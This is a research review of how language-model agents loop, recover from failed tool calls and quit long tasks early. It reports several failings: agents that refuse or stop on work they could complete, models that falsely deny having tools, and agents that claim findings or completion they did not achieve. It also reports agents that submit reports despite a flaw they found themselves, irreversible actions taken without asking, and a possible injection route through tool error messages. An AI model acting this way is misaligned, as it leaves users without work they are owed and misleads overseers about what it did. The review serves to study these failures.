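Three identical calls in a row occurred in only 34 of the 1,080 runs with cues. ToolPulse flagged 164 such calls, and the agent switched to another action immediately after 80 of them. After 60 of those 80, it repeated itself again later in the same run, so the change lasted in only 20 of the 164 cases (12%). The short reminder did best, with 4 lasting changes out of 16, compared with 6 out of 53 for advice from the second model, but these numbers are small.

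Agents responded better when the cue addressed a repeated error. They made a substantive correction after 100 of 110 warnings that the same error had recurred without any attempt to change the program or its surroundings, as judged by a language model. This count doesn't measure how many agents would have corrected themselves anyway, and a pilot study suggests that some would have. Without cues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the same call twice in a row on three occasions, and each time it moved on at the next step. With cues, it moved on after 58% to 89% of repeats, depending on the detector. Yang and colleagues therefore raised the threshold from two identical calls to three.

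The cues had little effect on how many patches passed the tests. Without them, 101 of 270 passed, and with them, 99 to 105 did. Token use fell in some settings, but most estimates were compatible with no change. Reminders could also distract an agent from a sensible repair. In one pilot task, the testing program was missing, and the unassisted agent installed it. With reminders about its errors, the agent first tried to write substitute code and installed the program only after more failures.

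### Letting another model choose

A second model can take over and choose the next action. Jev, the fast model in Yu and colleagues' text games, solved far more tasks when a larger model briefly took over than when the software only blocked its repeats. The second model in ToolPulse only gave advice and left the action to the agent, which may be one reason it helped less. It was also chosen for speed, so it may not have been any better than the agent at choosing actions. A handover requires extra model calls, but only when the first model is about to repeat itself.

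### Training on the agent's own loops

DeLoop changes the model itself. Chen and colleagues ran the agent on training tasks and looked for repeated calls that returned the same result. For each loop that the agent eventually left, they paired the repeated call, as the action to avoid, with the first later action that was different and wasn't itself a loop, as the action to prefer. In one pair, the agent searches a grid for an unvisited server and keeps getting the same coordinates because it hasn't marked that server as visited. The preferred action is to mark it.

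This takes no human labels or correct answers, and 82.6% of the 8,000 pairs for Qwen3-8B came from runs that failed. The researchers trained the model on the pairs with direct preference optimisation, a method that teaches a model to favour one response over another. It compares how far training has shifted the log-probability of each action, given the same history:

margin = (change for the preferred action) − (change for the repeated action)

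loss = −log σ(0.05 × margin), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

A larger margin gives a smaller loss. During training, the average log-probability of the preferred actions fell from −44.0 to −51.1, while that of the repeated actions fell from −40.6 to −132.6. The margin is the difference between these two changes, −7.1 − (−92.0), or 84.9. It grew because the repeated actions became far less likely, even though the preferred actions, which were the recorded recoveries, did not become more likely.

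The preferred actions still mattered. When the researchers replaced them with random actions from the same history, 41.9% of runs looped after training. Training the model only to imitate the preferred actions, without contrasting them with the repeated ones, left the rate at 37.7%.

For Qwen3-8B, loops became rare and token use fell by almost half, but the share of tasks solved barely changed. The larger models improved more, with success rates rising from 45.1% to 52.3% for Qwen3-14B and from 37.7% to 44.8% for Qwen3-32B. This recovered most of what they had lost when the harness summarised their histories.

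Loops fell partly because the trained model finished sooner. At 250 points where the untrained Qwen3-8B had looped, the trained model repeated the call in 6.0% of cases, compared with 15.6% before training, and submitted a final answer in 24.0%, up from 3.6%. With a higher learning rate, only 0.7% of runs looped, but the agent took an average of 1.6 steps and solved 19.3% of tasks, so a low loop rate can be misleading. Shorter runs don't explain all of the improvement from the standard training, because loops between the sixth and tenth steps also fell, from 22.3% of actions to 4.1%.

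The benefits also varied outside the main benchmark. On 830 web-research questions, the version with examples from other environments reduced the share of runs with loops from 22.4% to 1.2%, with the same accuracy. In ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, it looped less but also solved fewer tasks, 1.5% instead of 3.5%.

Training requires access to the model's weights, so developers who rent a closed model can't use DeLoop directly. Training can also discourage worthwhile retries. Chen and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B at 80 points where an earlier repeat had returned something new. The model repeated the call in 51.7% of samples before the training and 36.1% after it. If the call was to a service that had just come back online, some of the missing retries would have succeeded.

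## Ending the turn instead of repairing a failed tool call

People use the word "refusal" for three things a chat model does. A model may decline a request because carrying it out would do harm. It may falsely claim that it can't do something, such as saying it has no calendar access when a calendar tool is on its list. Or it may meet an error it could fix, explain the error and end the turn. The first is what the developer intended, but the other two leave a legitimate request unfulfilled when the model had the means to fulfil it.

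The agent's message doesn't always show which of these has happened, since an agent may cite a safety rule when nothing in the tool's result called for one. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) proposes detecting such cases by comparing the tool's result with the agent's next message, and warns that a badly calibrated check could suppress genuine refusals.

### A command the agent cannot run

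Unrepaired errors are easier to study because a tester can set up the failure and make sure that a repair exists. Xu and Wu took tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, replayed each one with correct calls up to a chosen point, made the next call fail and saved the state. Five OpenAI models then continued from that state. The experiment had 168 scenarios, 24 for each of seven types of failure. Each model ran every scenario three times with each of six error texts, for a total of 15,120 runs.

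A run counted as recovered if every service ended the turn in the state that the correct calls would have produced. The agents could make up to eight more calls, using only the task's own tools. They had no terminal, browser or clock.

For a support ticket that fails because the login has expired, the six texts were:

- "Operation failed."
- the cause alone, which is that no authenticated session exists
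- the cause and "Please re-authorize to continue."
- the cause and "Call ticket_login first."
- the cause and "Call close_ticket first.", which names an available tool but the wrong one
- the cause and "Please run: reddit-mcp-buddy --auth", a terminal command that the agent has no way to run

For three of the texts, the table shows the share of expired-login runs in which each model recovered. GPT-6 Astra is the largest GPT-6 model tested, and GPT-6 Luna is the smallest.

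| Model | Cause alone | Cause and terminal command | Cause and login tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 58% | 85% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% | 57% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 85% | 46% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75% | 6% | 75% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83% | 57% | 88% |
| Mean | 82% | 45% | 84% |

Most agents could work out the repair from the cause, and naming the login tool added little. The terminal command nearly halved the recovery rate. The repair took two calls, one to log in with the credentials from earlier in the conversation and one to repeat the failed request. After reading the command, GPT-6 Astra made only 0.6 calls on average and left 68 of its 72 runs unrepaired. In 48 of those, its closing message left the repair to the user by asking them to sign in or reconnect, saying that the service needed authentication first, or pointing to the command.

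The command comes from real software. Xu and Wu also collected 3,001 error messages from 150 widely used MCP servers, which offer tools to models through the Model Context Protocol. Of these, 949 include a next step for the caller, and about half of the suggested steps depend on something the server can't detect, such as whether the caller has a terminal. Such messages in web services were meant for human developers, who usually have one.

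For credential errors, 62 of the 67 suggested steps are to run a terminal command, change a configuration or visit a web page. But the server also offered a tool that could make the repair, as it did in the experiment, in only 12 of those 62 cases. In the other 50, an agent with only the server's tools can do no better than report the problem. The loss measured for GPT-6 Astra is therefore better evidence of how strongly one sentence can affect a model than of how often this happens in use.

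Tool developers can avoid the problem by naming a tool instead of the command. A developer who connects an agent to other people's servers can't rewrite the servers' messages but can filter them. Xu and Wu had GPT-6 Luna delete every sentence that suggested a next step before the agent read the message, which brought the recovery rate after the terminal command back to 82%. The filter was less precise on real error messages, removing the suggested step from 752 of 764 but leaving the rest of the text unchanged in only 548.

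### Rate limits and missing permissions

When the agent's own call was at fault, the wording of the error message made little difference. Agents corrected wrong units, missing fields, wrong tools and wrong identifiers in 79% to 99% of runs, and for each of these failures, every message produced a correction rate within four percentage points of the rate for "Operation failed." An agent can inspect a bad call in its history, but it can learn of an expired login, a missing permission or a rate limit only from the message, and the wording made a large difference for those failures.

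| What the message contains | Expired login | Missing permission | Rate limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Operation failed." | 61% | 0% | 59% |
| Cause alone | 82% | 0% | 5% |
| Cause and a correct step that names no tool | 84% | 28% | 6% |
| Cause and a correct step that names the tool | 84% | 53% | 88% |
| Cause and a wrong step the agent can try | 81% | 0% | 66% |
| Cause and a step outside the agent's tools | 45% | 0% | 8% |

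For rate limits, the correct step that names no tool was GitHub's own "Wait before retrying.", and only 6% of runs recovered after it. Recovery was just as low (5%) when the message gave only the cause, so agents stopped because they learned that they had hit a rate limit, not because they were told to wait. Recovery was much higher when agents were told only that the operation had failed, because many of them tried again and the retry worked.

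Stopping at a rate limit (HTTP status 429) or a forbidden request (403) follows the web standard, so only the results for expired logins are good evidence that agents don't attempt repairs they should make.

The rate-limit runs still help show what makes an agent continue. When the message said to wait a few seconds and call `place_order` again, agents recovered in 88% of runs, although they still had no way to wait. Even a suggested step that named the wrong tool led many of them to repeat the failed call. A retry took about one extra tool call and did no harm here, so retrying once before reporting would have served the user better than reporting straight away.

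### Do newer models take instructions too literally?

Xu and Wu call GPT-6 Astra's behaviour "literal compliance". On their account, newer models give more weight to written instructions, so they treat the step prescribed in an error message as the repair. When they can't carry out that step, they give up, although they could have made the repair another way. An older model is more likely to ignore the prescribed step and work out what the task needs.

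Developers' descriptions fit this account. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says that Astra can be more sensitive than earlier models to instructions in files it reads, and that unclear or conflicting guidance may make it pause early. Provencher, in *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra*, writes that the model takes boundaries seriously and may stop where its user would have been happy for it to continue. Anthropic likewise says Claude Fable 5 follows instructions well enough that a brief one can steer most behaviour, although Xu and Wu tested no Claude models.

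The experiment supports the account only in part, because the evidence for a trend across generations comes mostly from one model, GPT-6 Astra. The terminal command lowered recovery by 69 points for Astra and 18 for GPT-5.5, a clearly larger loss for Astra (difference of 51 points, interval 29 to 72). The other models provide weaker evidence. Recovery fell by 35 and 39 points for the two Sol models, which are a generation apart, and by only 26 for GPT-6 Luna, less than for GPT-5.6 Sol.

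The models also didn't follow every instruction. When a login had expired, agents recovered 81% of the time if the error message included a next step that named the wrong tool, one point less than if it gave only the cause. Some agents may have tried the wrong tool first, found that it also needed a login, and then logged in. A wrong suggestion does little damage if the agent can test it and see that it is wrong, but an agent without a terminal can't find out whether a suggested command would have helped. After a rate limit, agents told to "wait a few seconds and call again" couldn't wait, so they just called again. An agent that followed the instruction literally would have stopped when it couldn't wait.

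A readiness to return to the user could produce the same result. OpenAI describes as a separate trait that Astra is more likely than its predecessors to ask for clarification where they would have made an assumption. This can't be the whole explanation, because Astra recovered about as often as GPT-5.5 when it read only the cause. But users can run terminal commands, so reading one may lead the model to treat the repair as the user's job. OpenAI offers a prompt that tells the model to favour action and finish the task. Repeating the experiment with that prompt would help to separate the two explanations.

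### When a search tool declines to answer

Claude models respond differently to text in a tool's result, at least when the tool is a search engine. A search tool normally returns its best matches even when none of them contains the answer. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) built one that could instead return a message that it had found nothing reliable. They removed every article that held the answer to a question from a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages, then compared what agents did when the tool returned irrelevant passages and when it returned that message.

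Stopping is the right response here, or at least the cautious one. The questions came from two standard collections, 257 from one and 300 from the other, and the prompt told agents to say "unknown" if they could not answer. The table shows how often they said "unknown", averaged over the two collections. In the last column, the tool returned irrelevant passages as usual, but the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) required "unknown" whenever the results contained no evidence for an answer.

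| Agent | Irrelevant passages | Tool says it found nothing | Tool also suggests another query or "unknown" | System prompt requires "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 94% | 97% | 19% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 100% | 100% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 57% | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 3% | 5% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 4% | 6% | 21% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | 1% | 5% | not tested |

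The Qwen3 models nearly always accepted the tool's refusal. Haiku did so more often when the message also suggested what to do. A softer version, which returned the usual passages with a warning that they might be irrelevant, changed almost nothing.

Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly answered from memory. They were right in 39% of the cases where the tool had declined and wrong in about 43%. They took more notice of the system prompt than of the tool, but even when the system prompt explicitly required it, they answered "unknown" in at most about a fifth of cases. If the most capable recent models generally attended closely to written instructions, these two should have complied far more often. GPT-6 Astra's reaction to the terminal command may therefore be specific to that model, or to tasks where memory can't replace the tool.

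Search-R1 is a small model whose developers trained it to search by rewarding exact answers, so it never received a reward for answering "unknown". When the tool returned a refusal, the model searched more and then answered anyway. In 72% of its wrong answers, its reasoning included a finding that no search had returned. In one case, after four refusals in a row, it wrote that it had "found out" who the father of Laertes was.

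Unlike a working search engine, the one in this test had information about which answers were missing from its collection. When Chandradevan and colleagues replaced that information with a lightweight detector that guessed from the search scores, Qwen3-8B answered "unknown" in 26% of cases instead of 94%, because the detector missed most of the gaps. The detector also rejected a few questions that the collection could answer.

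### The same error in a different place

Haiku and the Qwen3 models were influenced more by the tool's message, and the newer Claude models by the system prompt. Woo and colleagues studied the effect of position on failed calls more directly, using 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

In their first study, an agent tried to look up something, such as a flight or a parcel, and got a temporary, correctable or permanent error. In one version, the error stayed in the tool's result, where a harness normally puts it. In another, software deleted the failed call and its result and described the failure in a note at the end of the user's message. The models used greedy decoding, so any difference in their actions came from the change in the history. The table shows how often each model's next action was correct, first with the error left in the tool's result and then with the note. Each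 figure covers 60 conversations.

| Model | Temporary: repeat the call | Correctable: fix the call | Permanent: stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% → 100% | 48% → 100% | 100% → 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% → 100% | 2% → 95% | 100% → 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% → 100% | 98% → 92% | 2% → 0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12% → 95% | 80% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30% → 100% | 13% → 100% | 100% → 93% |
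| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33% → 100% | 38% → 87% | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 42% → 97% | 33% → 93% | 100% → 98% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32% → 92% | 23% → 98% | 100% → 100% |

With the error in its usual place, Qwen3-8B never repeated a call after a temporary failure, almost never corrected a faulty call, and always stopped after a permanent failure. It apparently stopped regardless of the error, while Llama-3.1-8B kept calling regardless of the error. A perfect score for stopping or a high score for retrying may therefore reflect what the model does after any error. Only a comparison of all three columns shows whether a model distinguishes between errors.

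Moving the error into a note made most models act correctly on temporary and correctable errors. It also made the two smallest Qwen models more likely to make calls after permanent errors, when they should have stopped. Adding one sentence of advice, for example that the failure was temporary and a retry should work, solved this for every model except Llama-3.1-8B. Because the advice supplied the diagnosis, those runs test whether a model follows advice, not whether it can interpret an error.

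Deleting the failed exchange kept Llama models calling the tool. With the deletion, the note and the advice, Llama-3.1-8B called the same tool until it reached the turn limit in 55 of 60 conversations about a permanent error. Adding the line "Do not call any tool again." stopped it in none of 60. When the failed exchange stayed in the history and a new user message followed it, the model stopped in 59 of 60. The harm from deletion was clearest in the larger Llama-3.3-70B, which stopped correctly in 95% of cases with the error in its usual place, 2% after the deletion, and 100% with the exchange kept and a new message added. Gumaan's smallest agents also did badly when the harness deleted their failed calls, though in their case probably because the same history led to the same mistake.

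Woo and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the failed exchange and adding the note and the advice as a new message. They tried this on failures inserted into six real coding sessions, at 30 points in all. Correct next actions rose from about 21% to 56% for one Qwen model and from about 23% to 58% for another. (In their scenarios the record of a failure usually made a repeat less likely, so Gumaan's corrective gain was positive on average, but in about 12% of cases the record still encouraged a repeat.)

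In a working system, software has to recognise the error before it can give advice. The researchers' own software gave the right advice for only 29.8% of the explicit errors in ToolMaze and gave no advice for most of the others. Even so, with the software's help, three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters passed 28.3% of tasks with a temporary fault, up from 2.7%. The software had no measurable effect on Kraishan's 24 tasks.

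The clearest practical gain was that agents stopped properly. In coding tasks where a data service refused access, agents without the software repeated their requests and sometimes invented results. With the software, agents in all 12 runs reported the problem after a single request and wrote no results file. But the method also copies a tool's error text into a user message, and models usually give user messages more authority than tool output. A hostile tool could exploit this by putting instructions in its errors. Woo and colleagues mention this risk but did not test it.

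### Why most agents still try again

Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Function Calling* that agents rarely give up immediately after a failure, although the experiments above might suggest otherwise. Their benchmark, ToolBench-X, has 1,106 tasks, most of which involve four tools, and every task remains solvable after the researchers insert a fault. After a failed call, the twelve models first retried the same tool in 44% to 76% of runs, depending on the model, and ended the run at once in fewer than 12%.

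The difference comes partly from the kind of failure. ToolBench-X includes timeouts, connection errors and arguments lost on the way to the tool, all of which tend to prompt another call. Xu and Wu's agents also kept working when they could see a fault in their own call. When told only the cause of the failure, they recovered in 62% of runs on average across all seven failure types, and the early stops were concentrated in permission and rate-limit failures.

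The tasks differ too. An apology is a natural way to end a conversation after a single failed lookup. An agent halfway through a task with four tools already has some results and still needs to find an exact answer, which probably encourages it to continue. Model size is a less likely explanation, because Tian and colleagues tested Qwen models with about 35 billion parameters, as did Woo and colleagues.

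The counts also measure different things. ToolBench-X considers only the agent's first action after a failure, so an agent that retries once and then gives up counts as a retry there, but Xu and Wu would count it as ending without a repair. "The same tool" can also include a corrected call, whereas Woo and colleagues required an exact repeat after a temporary error. Tian and colleagues classed 26.7% of all failed runs as early abandonment, far more than the immediate endings would suggest, though that category also includes invalid answers. Their largest category, at 48.6%, was runs in which the agent kept using tools intensively and still failed.

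A retry is therefore a poor sign that an agent will recover. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, the best model in the benchmark, and GPT-4o both retried often, but Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite solved 51.3% of the tasks and GPT-4o solved 35.9%. Tian and colleagues also gave five models a second chance after a failure, using a sample of 200 tasks. Ten more rounds of interaction raised success by 3.5 to 11.5 percentage points, while a short hint about what was wrong with the tool raised it by 25.5 to 35.5 points. Most of these agents would keep trying but failed to identify what to change.

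### Training a model not to use its tools

Training a model on examples of tool use can cause it to falsely claim that it can't use a tool. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, trained Qwen3-4B partly on public collections of tool-using conversations. They tested it on 400 simple requests, each with a suitable tool. Before training, the model called the tool every time. Afterwards, it answered 374 requests without calling the tool, and in 255 of those answers it said it had no access to the tool it had been given. In most of the others, it worked out the result in prose.

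The researchers traced this to refusals in the training data. About 780 conversations from one NVIDIA collection contained phrases such as "I don't have access to tools that...", and about 16% of all the examples began without a tool call. The model apparently learned to give the same reply to any request for a calculation. Tests in the simulated office where it had trained did not reveal the problem, because every task there either needed a tool or was clearly off topic.

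Removing the refusals from the training data made the model call a tool for all 400 requests again. But those refusals had also taught it when to decline. Of 240 requests that none of the available tools could serve, it now declined 180, compared with 213 before any training. For instance, when asked for an external rate of return, it used a tool that calculates the internal rate of return.

Attempts to restore the skill caused other problems. In one version, Kovalenko and Redchych added examples in which a tool matched the subject of the request but couldn't do the job. The model then declined 215 of the 240, but in a simulated online shop it had never seen, it took 64 irreversible actions without asking first, up from 24. Examples that taught models to decline when a tool was missing had the opposite effect. Falcon3-3B almost stopped using tools in the shop. Its average fell from 6.2 calls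 per task to 0.01, and its success rate fell from 35% to 17%.

None of these requests involved a failed call, and the largest model had 4 billion parameters. The results explain how a model can come to deny having a tool, but they don't show why GPT-6 Astra stops after an error.

Training can also teach a model to continue after a failure. *PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on more than 50,000 conversations in which a tool fails and the agent recovers. During each run, software also looked up the most similar of about 55 known failures and gave the model the matching remedy. The share of failures that the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 recovered from rose from 24% to 90%, or to 61% without the lookup. The gain might be smaller with real tools, because GPT-5 wrote the recoveries for the training data, simulated the tools in the tests and graded the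 results.

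## Stopping a long task before it is finished

An agent can also stop early when no tool has failed. On a job that takes hundreds of steps, it may do the first part well, then write a closing message and end the run with most of the work undone. Some runs end unfinished because the agent uses up its budget of time, tool calls or tokens, or because the harness fails, for example by losing its connection to the model. A run counts as an early stop only if the model ends it with required work and budget remaining.

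### Quitting with most of the budget left

Liu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SkillHorizon*, built 1,050 tasks in seven simulated businesses. The tasks include arranging freight, closing accounts and publishing linked documents. A rule-based program first completed every task, which showed that each one was possible. Task length is the number of tokens in that program's tool calls and their results. The tasks fall into five length bands, the shortest up to 64K tokens and the longest up to 1M. In the document tasks, the agent has to publish 6 to 10 pages in the shortest band and 52 to 105 in the longest.

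The number of tool calls an agent may make grows with the task:

allowance = R + A/2, rounded up

R is the number of calls the program made, and A is the number of those that carried out business operations. The allowance is fairly generous, since successful agents typically needed only 8% to 12% more calls than the program.

Five models attempted every task, and 2,826 of the 5,250 runs failed. The agent submitted a final answer in 2,558 of the failures and ran out of calls in only 169. GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a final answer in 746 of its 855 failed runs.

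These counts overstate early stopping because they include agents that attempted everything but got part of it wrong before submitting a final answer. Liu and colleagues therefore separately counted failed answers submitted with less than a quarter of the goals met and more than half of the allowance unused. The table gives the share of such answers for two models, along with the median goals met and allowance unused in their failed answers.

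| Task length | GPT-5.6 Sol: goals met | Allowance unused | Stopped very early | Gemini 3.8 Flash: goals met | Allowance unused | Stopped very early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64K | 66.7% | 8.7% | 0% | 66.7% | 18.1% | 0% |
| 128K | 50.0% | 12.0% | 1.6% | 66.1% | 24.3% | 15.9% |
| 256K | 45.6% | 14.5% | 3.0% | 25.0% | 44.7% | 36.6% |
| 512K | 34.2% | 25.9% | 16.0% | 3.2% | 90.8% | 67.3% |
| 1M | 17.1% | 53.9% | 48.1% | 1.2% | 96.1% | 83.0% |

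Among failed answers with complete records, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped very early in about 124 of 723 (17%), and Gemini 3.8 Flash in about 313 of 576 (54%). Neither model did this on the shortest tasks. On the longest tasks, Gemini typically quit after using 4% of its calls, although it had completed most of the short ones.

These stops were not formatting mistakes, because the harness accepts a final answer only in a set form and then prompts the agent to confirm by submitting again. In one of the longest document tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a final answer after publishing 11 of 81 pages and using 172 of its 1,715 calls. When prompted to confirm, it submitted again without doing anything else. The harness had not yet condensed the history, so lost information can't explain the decision.

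Giving up after a single error doesn't explain much either. On the longest tasks, agents eventually repaired an average of 74% of the goals that had failed a check, and left only 10% without checking them again.

### One model in two harnesses

Liu and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex on 50 of the finance tasks, ten from each length band. Its success rate rose from 18% to 84%. The number of failed final answers fell from 38 to 8, and no run used up its allowance.

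Both runs used the same model, reasoning setting and allowance. In the first harness, the model wrote its calls as text in a prescribed format, up to 32 at a time, while in Codex it called the business tools directly. The harnesses also differed in how they connected to the model's provider and how they condensed the history, so we can't tell from the experiment which difference helped. Still, a developer who had seen only the first result would have badly misjudged what the model could finish.

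The finance rerun in Codex is weaker evidence about quitting early, because GPT-5.6 Sol quit least in finance. In the main evaluation it met between 86% and 94% of the separate finance goals, depending on task length, but failed nearly all the longer tasks as a whole. It usually did most of the work and missed something needed for final delivery. On the longest document and freight tasks, it met only 41% and 14% of the goals, respectively. Liu and colleagues didn't repeat those tasks in Codex, so nobody knows whether Codex would have kept the model going.

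The model clearly matters too. With the first harness, Grok 4.6 succeeded on 52% of the longest tasks and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 8%. One Grok run arranged all 256 bookings in a travel task after 3,571 calls, 170 of which returned errors. Even so, a ranking of models by how often they stop early may change with a different harness.

### Not knowing what is left

Some agents stop because they judge the task complete. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) studied 47 simulated cases in which an agent helps a patient obtain care, for example by replacing a broken walker. The agent must find out which insurer, clinic or supplier to contact, get the patient's permission and place the orders. It can take up to 150 actions and ends the case by calling a tool named `finish`.

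Fourteen models attempted each case three times. Of the 1,974 runs, 1,053 failed to reach all the required outcomes. In 744 of those, the agent called `finish` with required work unfinished, while 219 runs reached the action limit. Only 3% of the early finishes came before the agent had carried out any operation.

The harness keeps a file of what the agent has found out and how many actions remain, but never shows the agent the list of required outcomes, so the agent has to work out from the brief what counts as finished. In 330 of the 834 incomplete runs that ended before the limit, only information was missing, such as a document or confirmation that something had happened. For example, an agent may treat the case as finished once it has ordered the walker, but the grader requires evidence that the walker reached the patient's home.

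Two reviewers read the agents' closing summaries, and others settled their frequent disagreements (kappa was 0.48). Of the 717 summaries that clearly claimed the case was complete, 233 (32%) came from incomplete runs. At most about a third of the early finishes clearly claimed completion. In many of the rest, the agent had presumably identified unfinished work before it stopped.

Vasudevan and colleagues then gave two models a written route that was known to work. Gemini 3.7 Flash went from completing 38% of its runs to 97%, and Muse Spark 1.2 from 53% to 98%. Gemini's incomplete runs fell from 87, all of which had ended before the action limit, to four. Gemini could evidently keep working in the same harness when it had a next step to take.

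The researchers conclude that the main difficulty is finding the route. But a written route also shows what remains to be done, so the experiment can't separate models that don't know how to continue from models that don't know anything is left. Giving the models only the list of required outcomes would help distinguish the two. Ordinary obstacles seem to matter less. When the researchers removed delays, unanswered calls and misleading contacts, completion rose by 2 points for Muse Spark and fell by 8 for Gemini.

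### Why other agents run out of time

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, which tested 17 models on 46 tasks in a command-line terminal. The agents repaired data pipelines, reproduced experiments and played long games, with a 90-minute limit per task. Each task gives partial credit, and a run counts as resolved if it scores at least 0.95 out of 1.

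| Benchmark | Limit | Unsuccessful runs | Agent ended the run | Budget ran out | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillHorizon | tool calls, scaled to the task | 2,826 | 2,558 (91%) | 169 (6%) | 99 |
| BABA-Bench | 150 actions | 1,053 | 744 (71%) | 219 (21%) | 90 |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench | 90 minutes | 660 | 124 (19%) | 518 (78%) | 18 |

The last row leaves out 72 runs. Seventeen models and 46 tasks make 782 runs, and 50 passed, so there should be 732 unresolved runs, not 660. Even if all 72 were early stops, agents would have ended only 27% of the unresolved runs themselves, and time would have run out in 71%.

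Much of the difference comes from how tight the limits were. In the patient cases, the verified route takes a median of 16 operations, and the agent has 150 actions. The terminal tasks are much longer relative to their limit. Li and colleagues adjusted the tasks' difficulty by running a model with a 90-minute budget, and the average run in the final test lasted 88.9 minutes. With a limit this tight, an agent that would have given up after two hours counts as a timeout rather than an early stop.

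Most of the agents that timed out were also far from finishing. Their average scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.35 across models, so a few more minutes would not have been enough.

The two settings also give agents different signs that work remains. In a terminal, a crash or a failing test shows the agent what to fix next, whereas a phone call the agent hasn't made produces no error message. Such signs probably encourage terminal agents to keep going, although neither benchmark tests this directly.

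Terminal agents sometimes stop early once the visible problems are gone. In 14 of the 124 runs that agents ended themselves, the score was at least 0.75. Seven models stopped on the same task with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. Li and colleagues call these "false finishes" and attribute them to weak self-checking. The test design also partly explains them, because the public tests cover only simple examples and most of the score depends on harder, hidden ones. It is a weaker explanation for Kimi K2.6's early stops, since that model averaged only 0.11 on the runs it ended itself.

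### Finding a flaw and submitting anyway

An agent can also complete every stage of a task, find that the result is unsound and submit it unchanged. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eight combinations of model and harness on 100 research tasks based on published papers. Each agent had to form a hypothesis, run experiments, write a report and review its own work. A judge model then compared each report with the code, data and logs, looking for 45 types of failure.

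In 660 of the 800 runs (82.5%), the agent identified a serious flaw in its own work and still reported the original conclusion. One agent that was forecasting heating and cooling demand found that the baseline for its comparison was broken. It did not make the one-line fix, and it opened the abstract with the claim that this flaw undermined.

Leaving a required repair undone while budget remains fits the definition of an early stop. Counting the label "stopping early" would miss most such cases. That label and two related ones, for sticking with a failed approach and for polishing details, together make up about 3% of the failures the judge recorded. The judge agreed well with human experts overall (kappa of 0.75 on 50 runs), but Fei and colleagues consider labels of this kind less reliable than those that can be checked against a file.

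Fei and colleagues point out that these systems don't require the agent to revise its report in response to the review. The same model writes both, and the run ends whether or not they agree. If the agent calls its own report uninterpretable, a harness could reject the report until the agent changes either the result or the claim. Fei and colleagues did not test this.

### Telling an agent to keep going

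A simpler remedy is to tell the agent to finish the task, as in OpenAI's suggested prompt for GPT-6 Astra. The agents in *SkillHorizon* and *BABA-Bench* had similar instructions, but many still stopped early.

In their prompt, Liu and colleagues warn the agent that a final answer ends the whole task and "is not a progress update". They also tell it to compare the user's goal with the results so far before finishing. The warning addresses a habit that is harmless in conversation, where a model can hand over the first 11 pages and the user can write "carry on" a few seconds later. When nobody is there to reply, the same message ends the job. GPT-5.6 Sol may have stopped after 11 of 81 pages because of this habit, but other explanations are possible, and the model confirmed its decision after the harness had explained the consequences.

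In one of the patient cases, about a broken walker, the brief includes the instruction "Do not stop at finding equipment or starting a request" and then lists what else the agent should do. None of the 42 runs on that case reached all the required outcomes. It was among the hardest cases, with a verified route of 27 operations. Such instructions may have prevented some early stops, but neither benchmark compared agents with and without them.

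Listing the next steps helped more than a general request to continue, at least for the two models that received a written route. A question such as "Are you sure?" doesn't identify anything the agent has missed. A harness that checked the work and replied that 70 pages were still unpublished would give the agent something to do. Someone would first have to write down what counts as finished, which is easy for a set of pages and much harder for a research question.

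### When continuing is the mistake

Developers can also train a model to persist, and may overdo it. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained four copies of Qwen3-8B to imitate the same set of about 59,000 terminal runs by a stronger model. The copies differed only in how much of each run they learned from. They then gave each copy eight attempts at every task in Terminal-Bench, a standard set of terminal tasks.

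| Tokens used from each run | Successful attempts | Successes after recovering from an error | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| first 4K | 78 | 61 | 24 |
| first 8K | 97 | 72 | 25 |
| first 12K | 111 | 82 | 29 |
| first 16K | 110 | 83 | 26 |

Dang and colleagues report that the copy trained on the shortest extracts tended to stop too soon. Its training data included little of the later stages, in which the stronger model diagnoses errors and changes its approach. Lengthening the extracts from 12K to 16K tokens did not increase the number of successes, but successful runs grew from an average of 10.8 steps to 12.7. Among runs that included a recovery, the average rose from 12.6 steps to 15.1. The researchers call this over-persistence.

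Two extra steps are modest evidence, and part of the increase could be because the two copies succeeded on somewhat different tasks. Still, needless steps cost money, and each one could break something that already works.

Choosing which examples to train on helped more than making them longer. Dang and colleagues first trained a copy on the first 8K tokens of every run. They then extended training to 16K tokens, using only the longer runs whose later parts this copy predicted best. When they kept the best-predicted three quarters of the longer runs, successful attempts rose from 110 to 126.

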